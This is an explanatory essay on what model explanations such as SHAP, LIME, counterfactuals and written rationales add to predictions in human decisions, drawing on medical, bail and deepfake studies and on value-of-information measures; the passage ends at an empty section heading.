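# What explanations must add to model predictions to help people decide

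## How people use model predictions and explanations to decide

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model makes a prediction about a single case and a person decides what to do about it. The model is a program that has learned from past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a borrower will repay. Often the person also gets an explanation, which here means anything that accompanies a prediction to show why the model made it. Much of the work in explainable AI, the field that produces these explanations, is based on the expectation that people will decide better if they see the reasons for a prediction than if they see only the prediction.

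There are good reasons for a person to make the final decision. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes settings where letting a model act alone is risky, or where law and ethics rule it out. In these settings, the model makes a recommendation, and a doctor or judge decides and is responsible for the result. Most experiments use the same arrangement. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments on people working with AI, and people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

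### A biopsy decision

Suppose a physician must decide whether to order a biopsy, an invasive procedure that removes tissue for testing. A computer-vision model has processed the patient's chest radiograph and estimates a 30% risk of disease. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses a case like this to separate the parts of a decision. The *state* is the fact that determines how well an action turns out and that the physician does not know when acting, in this case whether the patient has the disease. The *action* is the physician's choice to order the biopsy or not. The *payoff* is the number that scores an action in a given state. In the paper's version, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Forgoing the biopsy scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1, because nobody observes the state without the procedure.

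The risk score concerns only the state. With these payoffs, the expected payoff of a biopsy equals the probability of disease, so a biopsy is the better choice whenever that probability exceeds the fixed payoff for leaving the patient alone. Guo and colleagues set that fixed payoff at 0.5 for illustration, so a patient with a 30% risk would not get a biopsy. Breast imaging uses a much lower threshold. According to *Evaluation of AI diagnostic systems for breast ultrasound*, BI-RADS, the field's standard reporting vocabulary, recommends a biopsy once the chance of malignancy reaches 2%, so the same patient would get one. The scoring scheme is crude, because a missed cancer scores the same as a healthy patient sent home, but it keeps the likelihood of disease separate from the consequences of each mistake.

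Radiologists already use this kind of support when looking for prostate cancer. In *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer*, less-experienced readers recommended fewer biopsies with AI support, and a larger share of those biopsies found clinically significant cancer. But sensitivity fell, meaning the readers also flagged fewer of the patients who had such a cancer. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the harm of missing a cancer compares with the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports a smaller benefit for experts and some help for residents in avoiding unproductive biopsies.

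### What the physician might see

The most common kind of explanation is *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME and illustrated it with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME makes many copies of the case with some of its parts removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the model's predictions, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights of that sum are the explanation. For an image, the parts are patches of similar pixels, so the physician would see the radiograph with the most influential patches highlighted.

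SHAP, the other usual method, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from the average prediction, the one the model would give if it knew nothing about this patient, and divides the gap between that average and the actual prediction among the inputs:

prediction = average prediction + contribution of input 1 + … + contribution of input M

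An input's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known. That change can depend on which other inputs are already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the inputs could be added. In an invented example, the average risk is 10%, a shadow in the right lung adds 17 points, the patient's age adds 6, and never having smoked subtracts 3, which brings the score to 30%. The physician learns that the shadow raised the score the most, but not whether it is a tumour.

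Instead of scores, the physician might see similar past cases. For medical images, Guo and colleagues use the most similar earlier case with the same predicted label and the most similar one with a different predicted label. Comparing the two shows roughly where the model separates one label from the other. If the display also includes the eventual findings for those earlier patients, the physician sees some real outcomes as well as predictions.

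A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement of the values that led to a score and of other values that would have led to a different score, with everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. They trained a model to score diabetes risk from eight variables and generated explanations of its scores. One of these, paraphrased, is that a woman's score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. For the biopsy patient, the explanation might be that a shadow half as wide would have lowered the predicted risk to 12%.

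Such a sentence describes the model's score, but it is easy to misread as medical advice. Wachter and colleagues compute it without a causal model of the disease, treating the variables as if each could change independently of the others. Lowering the woman's insulin level would lower her score, but the calculation doesn't show that it would lower her risk of diabetes. They accept that a medical professional choosing an intervention might need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model, and they point out that such models are hard to build.

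Language models can also explain an answer with a *written rationale*, prose that gives reasons for it. The rationale may refer to the shadow's irregular edge, mention a guideline and cite a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for dermatology. It answers clinical questions and links its answers to textbooks, guidelines and case reports. Unlike a highlighted radiograph, a written rationale can include facts from outside the case.

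A model's explanation may not report what produced its answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six language models to answer medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer, then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. The test was rough and used fairly small or older models, and a diagnosis based on several findings may not change when one is removed, so the figure probably overstates the mismatch between the models' explanations and what produced their answers. Still, a physician cannot assume that a fluent explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

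### The patient, the model and the model's mistakes

A physician who has studied one of these explanations may understand something better than before, but it matters what. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, examined 32 papers that tested explanations on people and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned one of three things:

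- **The true answer.** Does this patient have the disease? Researchers measure this kind of understanding by the accuracy of people's final decisions.
- **What the model will output.** Would the model give a high score to this radiograph? Here researchers hide the prediction and ask people to guess it, or ask how it would change with a different input.
- **When the model is wrong.** Is 30% badly off for this patient? The usual evidence is whether people follow the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

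Different people have reason to care about different items on this list. A loan applicant who wants to appeal may well need to know how the model treats applications like theirs, while a developer wants to find the model's errors. Chen and colleagues treat finding the true answer as the main goal for doctors, judges and loan officers.

People can get better at predicting a model's output without getting better at judging patients. A physician could learn from a hundred highlighted radiographs that the model gives high scores to shadows near the collarbone, and could then guess its output almost perfectly while knowing no more about whether such shadows are dangerous. In the advice set-up, being able to guess the output for the current case has no direct use, because the output is already on the screen.

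Knowing when the model is wrong is much closer to what the physician needs. If a question has only two possible answers, a physician who sees the model's answer and can tell whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. An explanation can sometimes help a physician with relevant knowledge recognise an error. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a data set in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. If an explanation listed the ID number as the main reason for a prediction, a physician would know at once to distrust the prediction, because physicians know that ID numbers do not cause disease.

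### Better together than apart

A person and a model achieve *complementary performance* when they do better together than either does alone. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, a physician alone judges 80 correctly and so does a model. If both are wrong about the same 20, their answers never differ, and the physician gains nothing by consulting the model. If they are wrong about different patients, they agree, correctly, on 60 and disagree on 40, with one of them right each time. The physician then gains only by telling, better than chance, whose answer to trust in each disagreement. Tossing a coin would get 20 of the 40 right, for a total of 80 again, while choosing the right answer in 30 of them would bring the total to 90.

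Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the model 73%, and people with the model's advice reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the model 73%, and people with the model's advice reached 69%. The advice helped people a great deal with the reviews, but they still fell short of complementary performance and would have done better to copy the model every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are weak at a task are also weak at judging when to trust advice about it, but they did not test this directly.

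The definition leaves open what "better" means. Recent philosophical work, such as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), compares the errors of the person, the model and the two together, and allows for the pair to settle on an answer that neither first proposed. Most experiments count correct answers, which treats every mistake alike, but some of a physician's mistakes are worse than others. Fairness also matters in parole decisions, and *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) warns that teams judged on accuracy alone may drift towards unfair decisions.

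### High hopes and mixed results

Ribeiro and colleagues thought it clear that a doctor with an intelligible explanation is "much better positioned to make a decision" with a model's help. They argue, sensibly, that people usually know something about their own field and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons for it. Bansal and colleagues describe the same hope that people will reject a bad recommendation when its explanation makes no sense.

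Testing whether explanations help people decide takes at least two groups, one that sees predictions with explanations and one that sees only predictions (the *prediction-alone condition*). The difference in how well the two groups decide is what the explanations added. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues included a third group with no AI. They found that predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further.

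Some earlier results look more encouraging because they compare people given explained predictions with people working alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed studies in which the explained predictions had helped, and found that in almost every case the model alone would have done better still. In one study, participants guessing people's income bracket scored 65% alone and 73% with the model, while the model alone scored 75%. Newer work still uses the comparison with unaided people. The 46 physicians recruited by Chanda and colleagues improved from 70.8% correct to 82.6% after seeing the system's answers and sources. No group saw the answers without the sources, so one cannot tell from the totals how much of this large gain came from the sources.

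Studies of whether explanations help people decide have had mixed results. Alufaisan and colleagues list two in which explanations improved on predictions alone, one about the fat content of meals in photographs and one about deceptive hotel reviews, but they also list others that found no benefit or even some harm. Explanations made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

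Chen and colleagues call the mixed results a puzzle. Their answer starts from *task-specific intuition*, which is what a person already knows or believes about the task, such as which marks on a radiograph ought to matter. Researchers often overlook this intuition when they build or test explanations. The physician who distrusts a prediction based on an ID number has it, but someone who has never heard of an ID number could read the same explanation and have no reason to object.

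## What an accurate prediction leaves undecided

Suppose the 30% in the biopsy example is exactly right, meaning that thirty of every hundred patients with that score have the disease. The physician still has to know how bad each kind of mistake would be, what acting on the prediction would change, and whether this patient resembles the others with the same score. The usual explanations mostly describe how the model got from its inputs to the 30% instead of addressing these questions.

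### What the outcomes are worth

Two patients with the same 30% risk of cancer can rightly make different choices about a biopsy. The first is otherwise healthy and considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 without the biopsy and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 with it, so this patient should have the biopsy. The second patient has advanced emphysema, which makes a needle in the lung more dangerous, and a heart condition that will probably prove fatal before a small tumour would. For this patient, a missed cancer is only twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The expected harm is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 without the biopsy and 0.7 with it, so this patient should decline.

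A biopsy is worthwhile when the risk of cancer exceeds 1/(1 + r), where a missed cancer is r times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold is 10% for the first patient and 33% for the second. The radiograph does not determine r, so even if a highlighted shadow convinced both patients that 30% is the right figure, the first would still be right to have the biopsy and the second to decline it.

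### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know how likely rain is. Someone who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

They write the payoff as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the action and Y is the outcome, and take the payoff function as known. The effect of the action on the payoff then has two parts:

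dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first part is the action's direct value, with the outcome held fixed. Estimating it requires a prediction of Y, just as the value of an umbrella depends on how hard it will rain. The second part is the value that comes from changing the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so its second part is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance is valuable only if it brings rain, so its first part is zero, and a forecast does not show whether dancing would help.

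A prediction that a patient has cancer can help a physician decide whether to do a biopsy, because taking a sample does not change whether the patient has cancer. Treatment is meant to change what happens to the patient, so to choose one, the physician needs to know how the patient would fare with it and without it. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same patient. A model that has learned from past patients usually predicts instead how similar patients fared under whatever care they received.

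The difference nearly caused harm in the mid-1990s, when a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one data set a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) But another system in the project, which learned readable rules, had produced one in which a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

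The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The project's doctors suspected that the patients' own habits helped too. People with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the episode. Outside hospital, their risk is much higher than average. A model with this pattern would have recommended sending patients with asthma home, even though they had survived because of hospital care.

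Testing the model on other patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so those with asthma would have survived too, and the model would have scored well. Its prediction was a good estimate of the risk of death under customary care, but the admitting physician needed to know the risk if the patient were sent home.

The project's researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern, but they could not read the network, so they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, it might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women got more aggressive care. They used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them find the weight and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate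 kind of readable model to 14,199 of the patients. It adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. The model showed the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

This was a success for readable models, but the model showed only that asthma lowered the score. Doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to explain why. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting their curves causally. Deleting the asthma term removes a misleading figure, but it doesn't give the physician the missing number, because records of asthma patients in intensive care contain little about how such patients would do at home.

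### Forecasts that come true

In the pneumonia case, people caught the problem before the model reached any patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a hospital starts using such a model, its accuracy may even improve as it harms patients. In the paper's hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them because the side effects are unpleasant. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the therapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it. The centre therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would have benefited and gives it to those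 who gain nothing from it.

Some invented survival rates show what happens to the model's accuracy:

| Tumour | Everyone gets radiotherapy | The model decides who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

If the two groups are the same size, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Someone who checked only how well the model separates survivors from the rest would conclude that it had improved. An explanation might add to this false confidence. A feature attribution would correctly show that the model predicted short survival because of fast growth, and a physician could well find that sensible, even though fast growth is also the reason to treat.

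A check of *calibration*, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, would work better here. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has done no good. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Using a helpful model should therefore make some of its predictions less accurate. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the model looks worse. A hospital that withdrew the model for that reason would be making a mistake.

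The proofs cover a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. But doctors do use forecasts this way. For example, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some care-givers at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other care-givers' patients. They also recommend building models that estimate the effect of treatment.

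### Changing the score without changing the patient

A counterfactual describes a change in the model's score, which may not mean a change in the patient's health, even though it looks more like a prediction of what acting would change than the other usual explanations do. The woman's insulin level was one example. In the pneumonia model, adding asthma to the record of a patient without it would even have lowered the predicted risk.

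König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, use the example of a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid. Taking cough drops might change the model's prediction by suppressing a symptom, but it would not change whether the visitor is infected. To see how often this matters, König and colleagues simulated people who followed the advice in counterfactual explanations. They had specified the causal relations in the simulation, so they could check the real outcome as well as the prediction. In three of their four settings, the model relied partly on effects of the outcome, such as symptoms, and following the advice changed the prediction as intended but almost never improved the outcome. In a simulated hiring task, the advice was only to improve the applicant's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the applicants who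 followed it remained unqualified.

Their own method recommends changing only the causes of the outcome, and it recommended that the same applicants get a degree or more experience. But it requires knowing at least which variables affect which, and they acknowledge that this knowledge is rarely available. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) had already objected to methods that turn counterfactual explanations directly into recommended actions without considering causal relations in the world.

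People can make the same mistake even without a recommendation. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another saw an AI system's prediction that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also saw a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. This group was more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors. The prediction alone had no detectable effect on the advice.

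Adding explanations to the prediction did not make people rate the factors as better predictors of salary, so the explanations apparently changed people's beliefs about causes. In a second experiment, telling people that AI systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, weakened the effect. Physicians may be harder to mislead, because they know more about disease than most people know about what determines salaries. Still, the explanations encouraged a causal belief without giving any evidence for it.

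### Right on average

A model that is right for 90% of patients overall may be right for only 45% of those in a minority group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 95% of the rest. The overall accuracy does not show which group the next patient belongs to. A confidence score for each prediction helps somewhat, if the scores are lower for cases the model is more likely to get wrong.

The physician may also know something the model doesn't. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model therefore couldn't distinguish a heart rate of 60 from one of 115, but a physician could by taking the patient's pulse. Researchers can calculate how much such a fact would improve the decision, and the improvement may be very small.

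Alufaisan and colleagues asked participants to judge whether defendants would reoffend or whether strangers had high incomes. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI's prediction was wrong, but explanations made no significant difference to this ability. The explanations were rules built from the same inputs the model used, such as a defendant's age and number of prior offences, so they could not add any information missing from those inputs.

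### What intensive-care clinicians asked for

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) saw all of this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians using an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, and often nobody can tell afterwards which treatment would have been best. Each clinician decided on intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for four patients from real hospital records. One case had no AI advice, one had only a recommendation, one had a recommendation with a SHAP chart, and one had a chart that scored five alternative treatments.

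The clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart, and said it increased their confidence more. But their decisions hardly changed: they agreed with the AI on both treatments about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation. The study was small and always presented the displays in the same order, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

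The SHAP chart might not have changed any decisions because it explained only why a patient was in a particular group. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and then picks the treatment with the best estimated results for each group. One clinician wanted to know why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart didn't show why, and the clinician rejected the advice.

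Several clinicians wanted evidence about effects. They liked the chart of alternatives because it compared the outcomes of different treatments, and one found this the most convincing reason to change a decision. Some would trust the system only after seeing rigorous evidence that it helped patients, and they most often suggested a randomised trial. The chart is closer to what a physician choosing a treatment needs, but its scores also come from records of past care. In the asthma example, the care patients received made their condition look less dangerous than it is. Similarly, a drug will look worse than it is if doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients and the records do not fully capture how sick they were.

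Eleven of the clinicians mentioned bedside checks that the system could not do, such as raising the patient's legs to test the response to fluid. One expected these checks to provide one or two pieces of data better than the algorithm's. Others missed being able to see how ill the patient looked.

Eight clinicians expected the system to follow the treatment guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. A system that only repeated the guidelines would add little, and some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, though it would be understandable for clinicians to distrust a system that departed from the guidelines. One clinician suggested training the AI to copy the clinician's own decisions so that it could handle routine cases at night.

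### When a prediction is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote their paper to make nearly the opposite complaint. They think economists pay so much attention to causal questions that they neglect the many decisions for which a good forecast would do. Their main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation brings months of pain and disability before it pays off, so it is futile for someone who dies within the year. The main thing to predict is whether the patient will live long enough to benefit, and they assume the operation has little effect on that after the first month. (They excluded deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself may have caused.)

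They trained a model on older Americans' records from before their operations. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the riskiest tenth, about 24% did. They estimated that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients of average risk instead would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit.

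Even here, the prediction does not settle whether to adopt the plan. The plan would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived, between three and four for each futile operation avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to wait with a painful joint. The riskiest patients might also have had the most to gain from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as more doctor visits for joint pain, and found none.

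They list other decisions of this kind, and some fit better than others. A prediction is enough to choose which restaurants to inspect, because the choice depends mostly on where the violations are, and an inspection cannot cause the violations it finds. It is less clear that a prediction is enough to choose which young people to enrol in a violence-prevention programme, because those at the highest risk may not be the ones the programme would help most.

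Bail falls in between. A judge needs to know how likely a defendant is to commit a crime if released, but the records show this only for defendants whom judges released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime while also reducing the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. They add that such benefits require specifying the payoffs and estimating without bias what would have happened under other decisions.

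The benefits can be large where the conditions hold. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each algorithm more than paid for itself. They take this as a reason to develop and test more algorithms, not necessarily to expand use of the ones they studied.

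As with the restaurant inspections, the biopsy decision follows once the physician has an accurate risk for this patient and knows how the patient weighs the two mistakes. An explanation of the 30% estimate can then improve the decision mainly by helping the physician see that this patient's risk is actually higher or lower.

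## Decision-relevant information and how to measure its value

Information is relevant to a decision if it can change which action is best, and its value is how much that change adds to the expected payoff. Learning that a patient's risk is 5% rather than 10%, for example, may not change what a physician should do. Measuring the value of information requires the actions, states and payoffs of the decision, and the probabilities that link the available information to the state. Together these make up a *decision problem*. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, assembled this definition from statistics and economics so that experimenters could say what a good decision would have been. They judge a choice by what the person could have known at the time, so taking an umbrella after a forecast of heavy rain is a good decision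 even if the day stays dry.

### What a fact is worth

The measure relies on an imaginary reasoner who knows all the probabilities in the problem. The reasoner sees some information, works out how likely each state now is, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The average of that payoff over everything the reasoner might see is the *rational benchmark*. If V is the information and v is one value it can take, such as a risk score of 60%, then:

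R(V) = sum over v of P(v) × max over actions of E[payoff | V = v]

A reasoner with no information has to choose one action for everybody:

R(∅) = max over actions of E[payoff]

The *value of information* is R(V) − R(∅). It is never negative, because the reasoner can always ignore V. No person who sees only V can do better on average than the benchmark R(V).

In the biopsy example, the payoff is 1 for a biopsy if the patient has the disease, 0 for a biopsy if not, and 0.5 for no biopsy. If 30% of patients have the disease, a biopsy has an expected payoff of 0.3, so a reasoner who knows nothing else orders no biopsies and R(∅) is 0.50. Suppose a model then puts 40% of patients in a group with a 60% risk and the rest in a group with a 10% risk. The reasoner orders biopsies only for the first group, and the benchmark rises to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54.

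| What the reasoner knows | Who gets a biopsy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 30% average | Nobody | 0.50 |
| The model's two groups | The 60% group | 0.54 |
| The groups, and a fact that splits the 60% group evenly into 90% and 30% | The 90% group | 0.58 |
| The groups, and a fact that splits the 10% group evenly into 5% and 15% | The 60% group | 0.54 |
| Whether each patient has the disease | Everyone with the disease | 0.65 |

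The fact that splits the high-risk group is worth as much as the model itself, because knowing it spares half of that group a biopsy they are better off without. Splitting the low-risk group adds nothing, because the resulting risks of 5% and 15% are both below the 50% at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile. Nobody's treatment changes, even though the predictions become sharper and a physician might find the second fact just as interesting.

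This fact would add something if the payoffs were different. If the payoff for forgoing a biopsy were only 0.12, a biopsy would be worthwhile above a 12% risk. Patients at 15% risk would then get a biopsy, and this fact would be worth 0.009. The other fact, which splits the high-risk group, would become worthless because 30% and 90% are both above 12%.

The value of a fact can also depend on what else the person knows. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags raise it to 83.1% if their errors are independent. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, neither flag has value alone, but the two together do. A hospital that tested the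 AI by itself on this decision would wrongly conclude that it was useless to its physicians.

### What the person's decisions already contain

The same model could be valuable in a clinic without a radiologist and worthless in one whose radiologists already notice everything it does. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, therefore measure what information would add to a person's own decisions. If D stands for the decisions the person makes without V, then:

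complementary information value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

R(D) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the person's decisions. The reasoning is that any information people use must eventually show up as variation in their decisions. The complementary value of V is small if V has little to do with the state, or if the person already uses V or equivalent information.

R(D) can differ from the person's own score. A physician who orders biopsies for everyone in the model's low-risk group and for nobody in the high-risk group would score 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26, much worse than ordering no biopsies. But a reasoner who knew of this habit could reverse every decision and score 0.54, so the model's groups have no complementary value. The physician can already tell the two groups apart and only needs to learn what to do with them. A milder, more realistic case is a physician who recognises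 the risky patients but orders too many biopsies overall.

Guo and colleagues estimate the complementary value from a set of past cases that records the information, the person's decision and the true state. They train one program to predict the state from the decision and the information together, and another to predict it from the decision alone. For each case, they find the best action given each program's probabilities and score both actions against the true state. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

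### Deepfakes and chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an existing experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Participants stated how confident they were that a video was fake, saw an AI's prediction, and could then revise their answer. Guo and colleagues scored answers by squared error. They expressed the value of each source of information as a percentage of the value of all the recorded information combined, which included the AI's predictions, the participants' answers and seven hand-coded features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions had about 65% of this value, and the participants' first answers had about 15%. The revised answers had about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions participants had just seen.

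Guo and colleagues suspect that people relied on the AI without processing the information in its predictions. But copying the predictions would have produced answers worth 65%, which is hard to reconcile with the 30%. It seems more likely that people followed the AI on only some videos, without much skill in choosing which. The analysis also pools all the participants, although a cautious person's 70% may mean the same as a bold person's 90%. The 15% may therefore understate what individual participants knew.

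The hand-coded features give some idea of what people had missed. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to the participants' first answers than to the AI's predictions, which suggests the AI already made more use of flicker. Knowing whether the video showed someone with dark skin would have added more to the AI's predictions than to the participants' answers. An explanation that drew attention to a flickering face would at least have pointed participants to something they were not using well.

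In the chest X-ray study, the state was whether a patient had a heart problem, as judged by two blood tests. Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on 12,229 test X-rays. Adding any one of the models to the reports would have contributed at least 20% of the total value available from the reports and models combined. The reports would also have added some value to every model.

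The second finding is more robust than the first. To make the analysis manageable, Guo and colleagues reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", which discards most of what a radiologist writes. Some of the information the models seemed to add may therefore have been in the full reports. But even in this reduced form, the reports added information to the models' predictions. The radiologists may have known things about the patients that were not in the image, or seen things in it that the models missed.

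These figures describe what an ideal reasoner could gain, and real people usually gain much less. Guo and colleagues also analysed data from 1,088 people who answered questions in four tasks before and after seeing an AI's advice. The table compares the complementary value of the advice with the actual fall in people's mean squared error:

| Task | Complementary value of the advice | Actual fall in error |
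|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

They conclude that the complementary value predicts how much the AI helps. Four tasks are not much evidence for this, and people gained more on the cities task than on the census task even though the advice had less to add. The measure is more convincing as an upper limit, because the actual gain did not exceed about 37% of the complementary value in any task.

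### When the payoffs are uncertain

All of these values depend on a payoff function, and often nobody knows the right one. Guo and colleagues therefore check whether one source of information is more valuable than another under every payoff function.

The check is possible because a choice between two actions depends on whether the risk is above a threshold, as in the biopsy decision. The payoffs only determine the threshold and how much is lost by being on the wrong side of it. For a state with two possible values, a more complicated payoff function is equivalent to a weighted mixture of these threshold choices. So if one model is worth at least as much as another at every threshold between 0 and 1, it is worth at least as much for every decision about that state. Statisticians call this ranking the Blackwell order. Guo and colleagues tested thresholds in steps of 0.01 and found that, of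 the five X-ray models, VisionTransformer ranked first and Inception v3 ranked last at every one.

Sometimes no source of information is best for everyone. In the biopsy example, one fact is worthless to a physician with a threshold of 12% and the other to a physician with a threshold of 50%, so neither is better for every physician. Even when one source is best for everyone, the check only ranks the sources, and the best one may still add too little to be worth obtaining.

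Unclear payoffs also make people's decisions harder to interpret. If participants do not know how an experimenter will score them, some may try to avoid missed cases while others try to avoid false alarms, so their answers differ for reasons unrelated to information. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best choice.

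One remedy is to ask people for probabilities instead of actions. Hullman and colleagues explain that any payoff function can be used to score a stated probability, by assigning the payoff of the action that would be best if that probability were correct. With the original biopsy payoffs, an answer of "70%" would be scored as choosing a biopsy and "20%" as choosing no biopsy.

### Truth, data and silent knowledge

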